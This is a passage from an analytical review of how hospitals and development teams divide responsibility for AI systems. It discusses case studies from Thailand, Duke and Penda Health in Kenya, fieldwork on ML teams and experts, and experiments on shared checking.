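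The Epic case falls somewhere between. Epic told hospitals to set their own thresholds, and many probably did so without testing the model first. But choosing a threshold assumes that the model is worth using, and Epic did not say in its statement who should decide that. In the cost case, the manufacturer did its job by building an accurate predictor and the hospitals did theirs by running their programmes, but apparently neither job included comparing the predictor's target with the programme's purpose. "Nobody was responsible" fairly describes that gap and the amiodarone one, as long as it means that nobody had the task, not that nobody was legally responsible.

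It can be unclear who is responsible for a failure even when the general duty is clear. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals, cites a case in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 clots that went undetected.

Each kind of gap needs its own remedy. If nobody has a task, the organisation can assign it. When someone neglects a task they already have, assigning it again will achieve little, and the organisation needs a way to notice the neglect, such as software that refuses to save a change without a log entry. Some owners also lack the means to do what they agreed to. The 2026 sepsis validation had 16 authors, many of them at large university hospitals. A small hospital that buys the same model has the same reason to test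 it, but may have no data scientist to do the work. Making that hospital responsible for local validation will mostly determine who gets blamed, unless the vendor or a larger neighbouring hospital helps.

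## Studies that followed clinical systems into use

Stored data show what hospital software did, but rarely how people worked with it. Other researchers have observed and interviewed clinic staff while a new system was coming into use. In Kenya, a network of clinics gave an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians so that researchers could compare them with the rest.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

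Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to Fudzilla. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. Google had developed a model that could grade the photographs on the spot.

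An earlier test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All of them were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show how the model would perform on the unclear images that clinics also produce.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Lighting was one reason. Pupils shrink in bright light, which darkens the photograph, and only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken. Nurses had always worked in these conditions, but the lighting became a serious problem only when the model began rejecting their images.

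Google had set a high standard for image quality as a safety measure, because a blurred photograph can hide disease. But under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and another day off work. The nurses knew how hard this was for some patients, and at some clinics they discouraged people from taking part. Google had chosen the cut-off for image quality without knowing how a rejection would affect patients.

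Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a remedy that changed the rules and did not require a better model. Eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. In a later study of 7,651 patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Retinal specialists still checked every image in that study, a safeguard that would be hard to keep given the shortage of specialists.

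### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Frontline clinicians at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina proposed a sepsis model in 2015. An earlier set of alerts had tired the staff without improving patients' outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the three years of work that led to the launch of Sepsis Watch in November 2018.

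Clinicians from several specialties decided what would count as sepsis. They chose the cut-offs and time windows for each measurement, in line with the measure the US government uses to assess hospitals' sepsis care. Epic, by contrast, had taken its original definition from billing codes.

Like Epic's original model, Duke's used treatments such as antibiotics as inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. This mattered less at Duke, because the hospital wanted to make sure patients got all the recommended treatment as well as detect sepsis early. Its patients often received some of the recommended tests and drugs but not the follow-up ones due three and six hours later, so an alert could still be useful when a doctor already suspected sepsis.

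The team based the threshold on the workload of the nurse who would receive the alerts, and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 flagged cases to check that the setting made sense. The model then had a three-month silent trial before launch.

Duke sent the alerts to its rapid-response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, because staff in the emergency department already had too many alerts. A nurse watched the list on a tablet and phoned the emergency physician about every patient who had sepsis or was at high risk. Patients went on the treatment list only after the physician confirmed the diagnosis.

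That procedure defined the nurses' role but left out much of what they had to do. Nurses who had had little contact with emergency physicians were now phoning them about patients the physicians were already treating. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, found that the nurses worked around the hierarchy between the professions and thought carefully about how to tell a doctor about a risk score. The nurses also drew on what they knew of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that organisations tend to overlook and undervalue it.

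Part of this work resulted from an earlier decision by Duke's clinical leaders to accept a model that was harder to interpret in return for better predictions. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes and that treatment is much the same for all of them. But physicians wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient, and the nurses had to answer. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The leaders who made the decision were clinicians too, so involving domain experts did not guarantee that anyone represented the nurses who would call the physicians.

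Duke could at least correct the arrangement after launch. Nurses had been phoning a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass treatment reminders to the bedside nurse. The team had them call the bedside nurse directly instead. A committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders approved such changes and received weekly reports. Its figures on prompt treatment covered only patients whom staff had put on the treatment list, so they left out any other septic patients. One of the committee's goals was also to promote use of the tool, which is awkward for a group that might have to restrict it.

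Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. They do not report whether patients did better. Their table of outcomes covers March to August 2018, before the launch. In that period, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, says that Sepsis Watch improved treatment, but supports this with figures from the same pre-launch table.

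*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (2024) provides better evidence on outcomes, though for a different model. It compared care in two emergency departments before and after the model was introduced. The share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose by 5.0 percentage points, and in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Patients received antibiotics sooner when a nurse reported telling the doctor or other provider about the alert, which happened in about 55% of cases. This suggests that telling the provider matters, but nurses may have been more likely to do so when patients were obviously ill. Other changes in the hospital could also have contributed to the fall in deaths.

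### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns, see most of the patients without a doctor present. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult. When the clinician pressed a button, the tool sent the patient's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returned advice.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some clinicians saved it for difficult cases, so it could not catch mistakes in cases they wrongly thought were simple. They also complained that it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

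Penda's own quality team audited 100 visits and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) and judged the advice potentially harmful in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 visits would be less than one in 1,000. The two groups may have looked at different kinds of advice or judged harm differently.

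The panel also found that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This may be because good advice usually requires a clinician to change a plan, while harmful advice often doesn't. When the researchers looked again at the most serious cases, they found that the tool's advice had often matched a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so the clinician could follow it by doing nothing.

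Penda's clinical and technical staff rebuilt the tool with the company that supplies its electronic records. From January 2025 it checked every visit in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal, but had to acknowledge a red one before continuing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the problems that testing and early use exposed:

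- **Timing.** The tool first gave its advice when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician finished a section of the notes.
- **Repeated alerts.** Acknowledging one red alert could set off another check of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. Engineers changed the trigger to stop this.
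- **Thresholds.** Missing vital signs continued to produce a red alert. Penda made the tool more lenient about incomplete medical histories, because clinicians could not have met its standard without a drastic change in how they worked.
- **Speed.** Staff who shadowed clinicians found that the tool had become slow, because so many people were using it at once. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

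Penda set its thresholds by writing plain-language instructions and examples for the language model. Clinicians could read these and say what was wrong, which they could not do with the numerical settings of a sepsis model.

The engineers had assumed that clinicians would write their notes promptly, but some wrote them after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, so the advice came too late to use. The night-shift example had a similar problem with readings typed in late, but here Penda noticed the delay, and its clinical managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

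Most seriously, red alerts did not always appear on the screen. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. The software did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. An engineer who checked only the model's output would have concluded that the tool had worked.

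Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use the new version. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then looked for errors in a sample of 5,666 visits.

| Errors in | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
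| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. At that stage, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left them unresolved about as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed respected clinicians at each clinic to coach the others, and showed everyone with the tool how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell from 35–40% of visits to 20%, while the rate among clinicians without the tool stayed at about 40%.

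Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions from March as evidence that this active support works. The support may well have helped, but the software had also improved and clinicians had had a month's practice. The ranges of uncertainty for the two periods overlap, and the effect on ordering tests was slightly smaller in the second period.

Many errors remained despite these reductions. The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, although two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one. The median visit was over three minutes longer with the tool, though Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* quotes the head of the records company as saying that it required no additional workload. Similar shares of patients said they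 felt no better eight days later, at 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fewer errors would make patients healthier. The randomised trial enrolled 9,691 patients across all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

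The trial did not show that patients benefited, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Fourteen days is also a short follow-up. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. An infant with an undetected defect might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

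In the trial, Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans than those without it. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians often didn't fully follow its red alerts, which were its most urgent advice. The physicians considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them fully and ignored 23%. This is consistent with Penda's belief that clinicians need coaching and feedback. But the notes improved without new incentives. Clinicians in both groups also worked at clinics that had offered the first version of the tool to everyone in 2024. If the comparison group had already learned from it, the trial would understate how much the tool can help clinicians who have never used it.

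### Did joint working make the difference?

At both Duke and Penda, clinicians decided which problems deserved an alert, and the organisation limited interruptions to what staff could handle. Both organisations kept monitoring how people used the tool after launch. They could also change the software and the working routine together, as Duke did when it altered the nurses' calls and Penda did when it changed the timing of advice and notes. A hospital that buys a finished model can usually change its own routine and a few settings, but has to ask the vendor for anything else.

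These practices solved real problems, and in several cases the studies show how. Testing GPT-4o on its own would not have revealed the reversed plans or the late notes at Penda. It is harder to show that projects organised this way do better overall.

Duke had the support of senior leaders and could spare thousands of hours of staff time. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and already audited its clinicians' work. Organisations with money, good data and willing staff can run joint teams, but they might also get good results from a tool that engineers had built alone. A joint project that failed at a hospital without these advantages would be less likely to lead to a published study.

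Many of the researchers were studying their own work. Google employees studied Google's model, and Sarro and Elish both co-wrote Duke's account. OpenAI paid for the first Penda study, and its employees helped write it. The later trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although two of its authors held stock options in Penda. Insiders can describe details that a visitor would never see, and these researchers published unwelcome findings, such as the rejected photographs and the longer visits. But the two reviews of Penda's first version show how much a safety result can depend on who judges it.

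Penda's randomised comparisons do not solve the problem either. They measured the effect of AI Consult by comparing clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, not the effect of developing and running it jointly. Both groups had the same managers, and the same clinical and technical staff maintained the software. Researchers also cannot easily get an answer by combining studies. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) found that the published studies differed too much in design, setting and outcome to pool.

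A direct test would give the same model to many clinics and vary who controls it. At randomly chosen clinics, clinicians and engineers could jointly adjust the thresholds and the routine, while the others would receive a fixed version and a support phone number. Each clinic would count as roughly one observation, so even a network the size of Penda's would have only eight clinics in each group. Experiments on a single handoff are much cheaper to run, but they leave out most of what the nurses at Duke had to do.

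## Fieldwork inside development teams and hospitals

The accounts from Duke and Penda focus on systems that clinicians were already using or about to use. By then, somebody has decided what to build, where the data will come from and who will test the result. Researchers have studied those earlier decisions by interviewing the people who make them, and occasionally by joining a team for months or years.

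### Requirements, data and integration

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations that were putting machine learning into products. Most were data scientists or software engineers, so many of the disputes they described were between two kinds of engineer. The interviews took place before the boom in products built on large language models, so the counts describe how teams worked then.

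Thirteen of the organisations built a model first and designed a product around it later. Their data scientists sometimes received only some data and an instruction to predict something accurately. One team's customers liked the predictions but not how the system looked or worked. Another 13 organisations started with the product, and the people planning it sometimes promised what no model could deliver. One project manager wanted to claim that the system would produce no false positives. The remaining two organisations planned the model and the product together and reported fewer problems, although two cases are limited evidence.

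Under all three arrangements, data scientists seldom received requirements for anything except accuracy and data security. Only two people on model teams had received any fairness requirements.

Training data caused more disputes than anything else. One team was asked to build a model from a spreadsheet with 50 rows. A member of that team wanted to spend a week or two with one person who understood the data, because a data scientist who misreads the data early will build on the mistake. Other teams' data changed without warning, much as Brigham's drug code did. Data scientists often had little power to prevent this. One asked the company's data warehouse team for help and got almost none, because the project's value to the business was hard to show.

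The next disputes came when teams combined the model with the rest of the software. Some were about terminology, since "performance" means accuracy to many data scientists and speed to many software engineers. Others were about testing. Several data scientists said their responsibility ended once they had delivered an accurate model, while several product teams had no plan to test the combined system. Some companies gave this testing to a quality department that had never tested machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how the system behaved in use, and the people who built the model could not always see the data.

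Nahar and colleagues recommend defining responsibilities more carefully. *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Lima and colleagues, 2024) found that practitioners tend to agree. The researchers asked seven people in two focus groups to rate six recommendations taken from earlier papers, including the one by Nahar and colleagues. The ratings show that the advice sounds right to experienced engineers, but not that it works.

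### Unclear roles at a semiconductor company

Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, interviewed 12 people at one global semiconductor company. The company has no central machine learning team, and staff from different departments join projects as needed (a matrix organisation). The researchers identified 16 challenges, and participants mentioned unclear roles most often. One participant said that the boundaries between roles are unclear and that people tend to assume other departments are responsible for data storage and infrastructure.

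Some problems required both domain and engineering knowledge. A shared database recorded types of measurement as numbers without explaining what the numbers meant, so finding the right data took domain expertise as well as technical work. A data scientist described a model that flagged more defects than human inspectors did, which some colleagues took as a sign that it was worse. The model might have been catching defects that people missed, or flagging harmless marks. To find out, someone who can retrieve the disputed images has to review them with someone who knows what a defect looks like.

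Talking earlier could save a lot of work. A process engineer recalled a project that was expected to need 100 hours of integration but took about two hours after the departments talked directly.

The paper's abstract calls unclear roles "the most critical" challenge based on how many people mentioned it, not how much damage it did. The paper also ranks staff shortage and work overload as separate challenges, although its main example of both is the same data scientist, who had several people's work to do. A company representative introduced each interview before leaving the call, and participants could later delete parts of their transcripts, so the published account may be milder than what they would have told a friend.

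Participants most often suggested regular meetings as a remedy, and only four suggested clearer roles. A fixed job description may not help much when people change projects often. Azamnouri and colleagues conclude that overlapping roles are tolerable as long as each project defines who is responsible for what.

### How expert judgement passed to an automated judge

In interviews, researchers learn only what people remember and choose to tell. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Annalisa Szymanski of the University of Notre Dame also joined a development team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025. The team's three developers were building a chatbot at a private American university to advise instructors on their teaching. Most of the domain experts came from the university's teaching centre, whose consultants give such advice in person. Szymanski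 observed the work for 70.8 hours, read the team's messages and interviewed both developers and experts.

The developers needed examples of good advice, both to train the chatbot and to judge its answers. They first hoped to record real consultations, but instructors sometimes bring problems that could harm their careers, and a recording might have kept them from speaking openly or coming at all. The team then staged a few conversations with four volunteers, but these produced too little material, and the transcripts needed heavy editing. Finally, they built a chatbot that simulated an instructor with a problem. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed replies to it and produced just over 130 dialogues.

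Each change made the data easier to collect but less like a real consultation. The problems the simulator presented became repetitive. One expert could tolerate only two or three conversations in one sitting and looked for the more interesting ones. If others did the same, the data would contain too few of the ordinary questions that instructors ask most.

The team decided that 130 dialogues were too few for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples), so the developers generated synthetic dialogues in the same style until they had 1,000. Because they were short of time, they checked the synthetic dialogues only by seeing how the chatbot performed after training on them. That test is useful, but a bad answer from the chatbot would not show whether the fault lay in the synthetic dialogues, the experts' originals or the training.

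An expert spending five minutes on each dialogue could have spot-checked 50 in about four hours. If the sample was random and all 50 were sound, the share of bad dialogues in the full set would probably be below 6%. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts review synthetic examples in this kind of project.

The developers also needed a way to score thousands of possible answers without asking an expert about each one. They chose an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. They drafted criteria based on online guides, but these seemed too generic. The project manager guessed that the draft criteria would rate six out of ten and that experts could raise them to nine.

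The team held three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each, or nine hours of expert time. The experts edited the criteria and compared the judge's scores with their own opinions, which sometimes differed. They could not see new scores immediately after changing a criterion, so most of their edits were small. Some also lost track of whether they should be assessing the chatbot or the criteria.

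To check how well the judge captured the experts' standards, the team asked experts to rate some of the same answers. Each rating meant reading a whole conversation, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a score and a reason. The task soon proved too tedious, and the developers took it over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They then adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and developers' manual ratings.

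The judge's agreement with the developers was now partly a proxy for its agreement with the experts, and small differences can add up. Suppose developers and experts give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 85% of answers, and the judge matches the developers on 85%. The judge could then match the experts on anywhere from 70% to 100% of answers, depending on how much the two sets of disagreements overlap. Only new ratings from experts would narrow that range.

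The developers also changed which criteria counted. When nearly every answer earned a perfect score on one criterion, the technical lead thought it might not be important because it did not help distinguish two models. That reasoning works for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether either is fit to use. Confidentiality still matters even if both chatbots always respect it, and the next update might change that behavior.

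Most of the training examples and much of the scoring no longer came from experts, although nobody had set out to push them aside. The developers valued the experts' advice, paid them, and met a scholar from the teaching centre twice a week. The change came from several transfers of work away from the experts, each of which solved a real problem of time, privacy or boredom.

The study ended before the chatbot went into use, so it can't show whether any of this led to worse advice. It also followed only one team. Poor teaching advice usually does less harm than a missed case of sepsis. Szymanski had worked on expert evaluation of language models before and sometimes helped run the sessions, which gave the study unusual access but may have influenced the sessions.

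### After someone finds a fault

Even a reliable judge is useful only if someone acts on its scores. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on products built with language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen described having evaluation results they couldn't turn into improvements, which is the gap in the title.

Sometimes the result was too vague. A young Black woman who tested a training chatbot found it patronising. Its developers had not noticed this and accepted that she was right, but they could not tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its answers. Other results were precise but had many possible causes. A low score might come from the model, its settings, the wording of its instructions, or the search that finds documents for it to use. One participant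 said a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve without knowing what caused it.

Other teams had never agreed what a bad result should lead to. One participant's team argued about what to measure and settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the chatbot's answers rested on the customer's documents, because it was the option they rejected least. The participant then asked what would happen if the score came out at 0.5. The best answer was that the team would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant described colleagues who heard about faults late in a project, launched anyway, and left problems that "nobody's ever going to invest in".

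These cases need different remedies, although Van der Maden and colleagues group them together. An engineer who can't locate a fault needs better tests, while a team that knows about a fault and launches anyway needs someone with the authority to stop the launch. The question of who has that authority also arises when red teamers report to a developer.

For locating faults, the researchers collected practices from teams that seemed to manage better:

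- **Plan the tests with the product.** For each part, the team writes down the likeliest failure, how anyone would notice it, and what they could change in response. One participant used a hazard analysis that grew out of Leveson's STAMP and tied every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement was in trouble.
- **Ask experts for reasons.** A lawyer who marks an answer wrong gives an engineer little to work with. If the lawyer adds that the answer relies on a repealed law, the engineer knows to check the document collection.
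- **Change one thing at a time.** The team records the effect of each change before making another.

These habits are sensible, but the evidence for them is that some participants found them helpful. The interviewers did not watch the teams at work or compare products made with and without these habits.

### Who has the power

In the chatbot project, experts were respected colleagues whose knowledge gradually became data. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) describes a harsher relationship. It draws on 68 interviews with developers building AI for places with few resources. Farmers, radiologists and other experts helped create the datasets, but developers treated them as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts for being corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried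 to improve quality by disciplining them.

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this *deskilling* because it uses a small part of what a person knows and ignores the rest. They want experts to help create both the datasets and the models. Their interviews are good evidence of what developers thought of the experts, since few people would invent such opinions about their own partners, but much weaker evidence of why the data were poor. Finding that out would require hearing from the farmers too.

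*What Makes An Expert?* (2024) reviewed 112 publications about machine learning systems that mentioned experts or expertise, and found a milder form of the same pattern. Many of the publications never defined who counted as an expert, and developers tended to use experts for tasks such as labelling data. The review adds that experts with more social power are less exposed to exploitation, but it also cites work on the deskilling of doctors.

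Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, found that developers could not easily take what they needed from experts and move on. They spent two years following developers who were building a system to help a large international organisation choose job candidates. The developers first aimed to get the human resources staff "out the loop", so that the model could learn from data what made a good candidate. But the system also had to be relevant to people who hired for a living, and the developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. The developers and experts eventually arrived at a way of working that combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

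These findings may differ because some experts had more power to refuse than others. A recruiter who finds a hiring system useless can ignore it or complain to a manager in the same organisation. A farmer who supplies data for someone else's product has much less influence over what happens to it. If this explanation is right, developers return to experts when they need the experts' cooperation, and the hiring study is weak evidence about projects where they don't need it.

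Experts with the power to refuse create problems of their own. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024), in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, spent four years following AI developers at a large fashion company. The developers needed to learn from store managers, finance managers and the people who allocate stock, but could not order any of them to help. The researchers compared two projects by the same developers, one in which they obtained the experts' knowledge and one in which they failed. Three conditions favoured success:

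- It was clear whose job the task was.
- The task was a central part of that person's work.
- Different people did the task in much the same way.

Without these conditions, the developers struggled to identify the right experts, and the knowledge they wanted was spread among many people. A sepsis team could have the same trouble if every ward enters vital signs differently, because an engineer who interviews one nurse will learn only how that nurse's ward does it.

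This is one of the few field studies to compare a success with a failure. The same developers worked on both projects, so the difference can't be explained by one team being more skilled. But the projects differed in three ways, and the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Narayanan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which complaining to an expert's manager failed or backfired because the expert thought it was unfair. A common manager may therefore not solve the problem of joint checks.

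Experts may also hold back because they fear being replaced. One teaching consultant told Szymanski about giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it might replace the consultant. Trust in their own university was one reason the experts took part, and they said they would have felt less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues suggest telling experts in advance whether developers will use their work for training, evaluation or both, and agreeing on limits to that use. Besides being ethical, this could help developers get candid advice.

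### Monitoring and responsibility in hospitals

In hospitals, the dispute is often about who looks after a system once it is running. Kellie Owens, who leads the development of an AI governance system at the hospital group NYU Langone, interviewed 21 experts involved in introducing AI into healthcare. Owens uses the term "responsibility vacuum" for maintenance and monitoring that health systems define poorly, carry out inconsistently and undervalue.

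Monitoring is easy to undervalue because, when it works, the visible result is that nothing went wrong. The nurses at Duke similarly got little recognition for their phone calls.

The responsibility vacuum also exists outside medicine. Nahar and colleagues found that most of the organisations they studied did not monitor models in use, and that responsibility for monitoring was often neither planned nor assigned. Since the problem appeared in two sets of interviews in different industries, it is less likely to come from something specific to hospitals, such as medical hierarchy.

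Radiology departments had to face these questions early because they use so much software. *The wild west of medicine* is based on interviews with radiologists, medical physicists and researchers in American and British departments, along with a few people from industry and regulators. The interviews covered how departments adopt and govern AI, and how clinical staff see their own responsibility for its results. Medical physicists are especially interesting because they work beside clinicians and understand machines, as Fritz Hager did at the Tyler hospital.

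The researchers gave priority to people who had served on AI governance committees. These people can explain the official arrangements better than most of their colleagues, but they may know less about what happens when a tool fails overnight. Departments with a committee are also probably better organised than those without one.

Some scholars worry more about a "responsibility gap" than about neglected tasks. The gap arises when a machine learning system contributes to an error and nobody can fairly be held responsible. One response is to share responsibility among everyone involved, including the researchers who developed the model. *Suspended responsibility* (2025) examines the problems with including these researchers.

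Porter and colleagues distinguish senses of responsibility that help explain why this is difficult. A researcher can reasonably be given the task of documenting the training data and the model's known weaknesses, but it is harder to justify making the researcher answer for a particular patient's treatment. By the time a hospital uses the model, the researcher may have changed jobs and may not know which hospital has it or how staff respond to its alerts. The researcher helped cause the patient's outcome but might have had no way to foresee it.

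Giving someone the task of monitoring a model, and the means to do it, would also narrow the responsibility gap, because others could then fairly ask that person to explain a missed warning.

### What interviews cannot establish

These studies cannot show how common a problem is. Nahar and colleagues chose varied organisations, so although 11 of the 28 collected data from systems in use, the national rate may not be 39%. Interviewers often stop recruiting once participants raise no new problems. That is a good way to discover what kinds of problem exist, but it gives rare and common ones similar weight. Surveys are better for finding out how many hospitals monitor their models.

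The studies do not measure harm either. Participants described wasted weeks, bad data and faults that nobody repaired, but the researchers did not trace these to injured patients or failed products. Participants may also be mistaken when they blame a delay on unclear roles. Like the accident inquiries, the studies usually have no successful project for comparison.

Most of the evidence also comes from the engineering side. The studies by Nahar, Azamnouri, Busquim, van der Maden, Sambasivan and their colleagues drew on about 150 interviews or participants, but their sample descriptions identify only four people as working in the domain: two domain experts in the study by Nahar and colleagues, and a process engineer and a physicist at the semiconductor company, who both had at least five years' experience of machine learning. When engineers say that experts supplied poor data or expected the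 impossible, the studies rarely include the experts' account. Researchers could correct this by separately interviewing both parties to the same handoff and comparing what each thought the other had agreed to do.

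## Controlled experiments on shared checking and handoffs

Interviews can show how a team divided its work, but not whether a different division would have worked better. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning teams to different divisions of work, but no published experiment appears to have done so with domain experts and engineers who share responsibility for an AI system. The closest experiments vary what one person believes about a partner, how members of one profession pass on information, or who is in charge of a team of AI agents.

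### Telling physicians who is responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) came closest. Liu and Wu randomly assigned physicians to read different statements about how clinicians and AI developers divide responsibility. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then change the diagnosis. The analysis covered 96 physicians, 24 in each of four groups.

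| What the physicians read | Correct diagnoses, of 240 | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 142 | 0.15 |
| The clinician is solely responsible | 143 | 0.19 |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 119 | 0.38 |
| A prompt to verify and take responsibility, shown when they disagreed with the AI | 172 | 0.04 |

The gap ranges from 0 to 1, and a small gap means that physicians were about as confident as they should have been. Sharing responsibility equally clearly widened the gap. Physicians also made fewer correct diagnoses under equal sharing, but that drop could be due to chance. Sole responsibility made no detectable difference, so telling people that they will answer for a decision may not improve the decision.

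The prompt at the moment of disagreement worked best, but it may not explain the whole effect. According to the protocol for *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures*, physicians in that group also saw how confident the AI was, which could have helped them decide when to trust it. The protocol also describes equal sharing as being between the clinician and "the AI system", whereas the published paper refers to the system's developers. Physicians might react differently to sharing responsibility with a program than with the people who built it. No engineers took part, so the experiment can't show how a statement about responsibility would affect them.

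Two other experiments did involve people with different knowledge. In *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, Ali Niknafs and Berry tested Berry's earlier observation that an outsider's "stupid questions" are valuable. They needed a subject that each participant would know either well or not at all, so they chose word processing that mixes right-to-left languages such as Persian with left-to-right ones. Small teams of students had half an hour to think of features, and judges rated the ideas from a merged list that did not show which team had produced them. Teams that mixed insiders and outsiders did somewhat better than teams of insiders, although Niknafs and Berry call the results inconclusive. They concluded that the useful outsiders were those with a background in computing.

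*Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, a 2016 experiment on interviews with customers, found that an analyst's knowledge of the subject had a small effect on how much the analyst learned, while the choice of interviewee had a large one. An engineer who wants to know how a ward records vital signs may therefore gain more from finding the right nurse than from reading about nursing first. Both experiments measured ideas or information gathered before anyone built anything, so neither shows who would catch a fault in a finished system.

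### Two people checking the same thing

Sagan's warning that backups may slacken has firmer experimental support. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated process. They worked either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

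If partners missed failures independently and each found 25% fewer than a lone monitor, a pair would do no better than a lone monitor only if the lone monitor found at least 89% of failures. So either the lone monitors were very good, or the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs' advantage was too small for the experiments to detect.

The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. Each then did about as well as someone working alone, and pairs together did better than individuals. A hospital could copy this cheaply by recording who checked what and later telling each person which faults they had missed.

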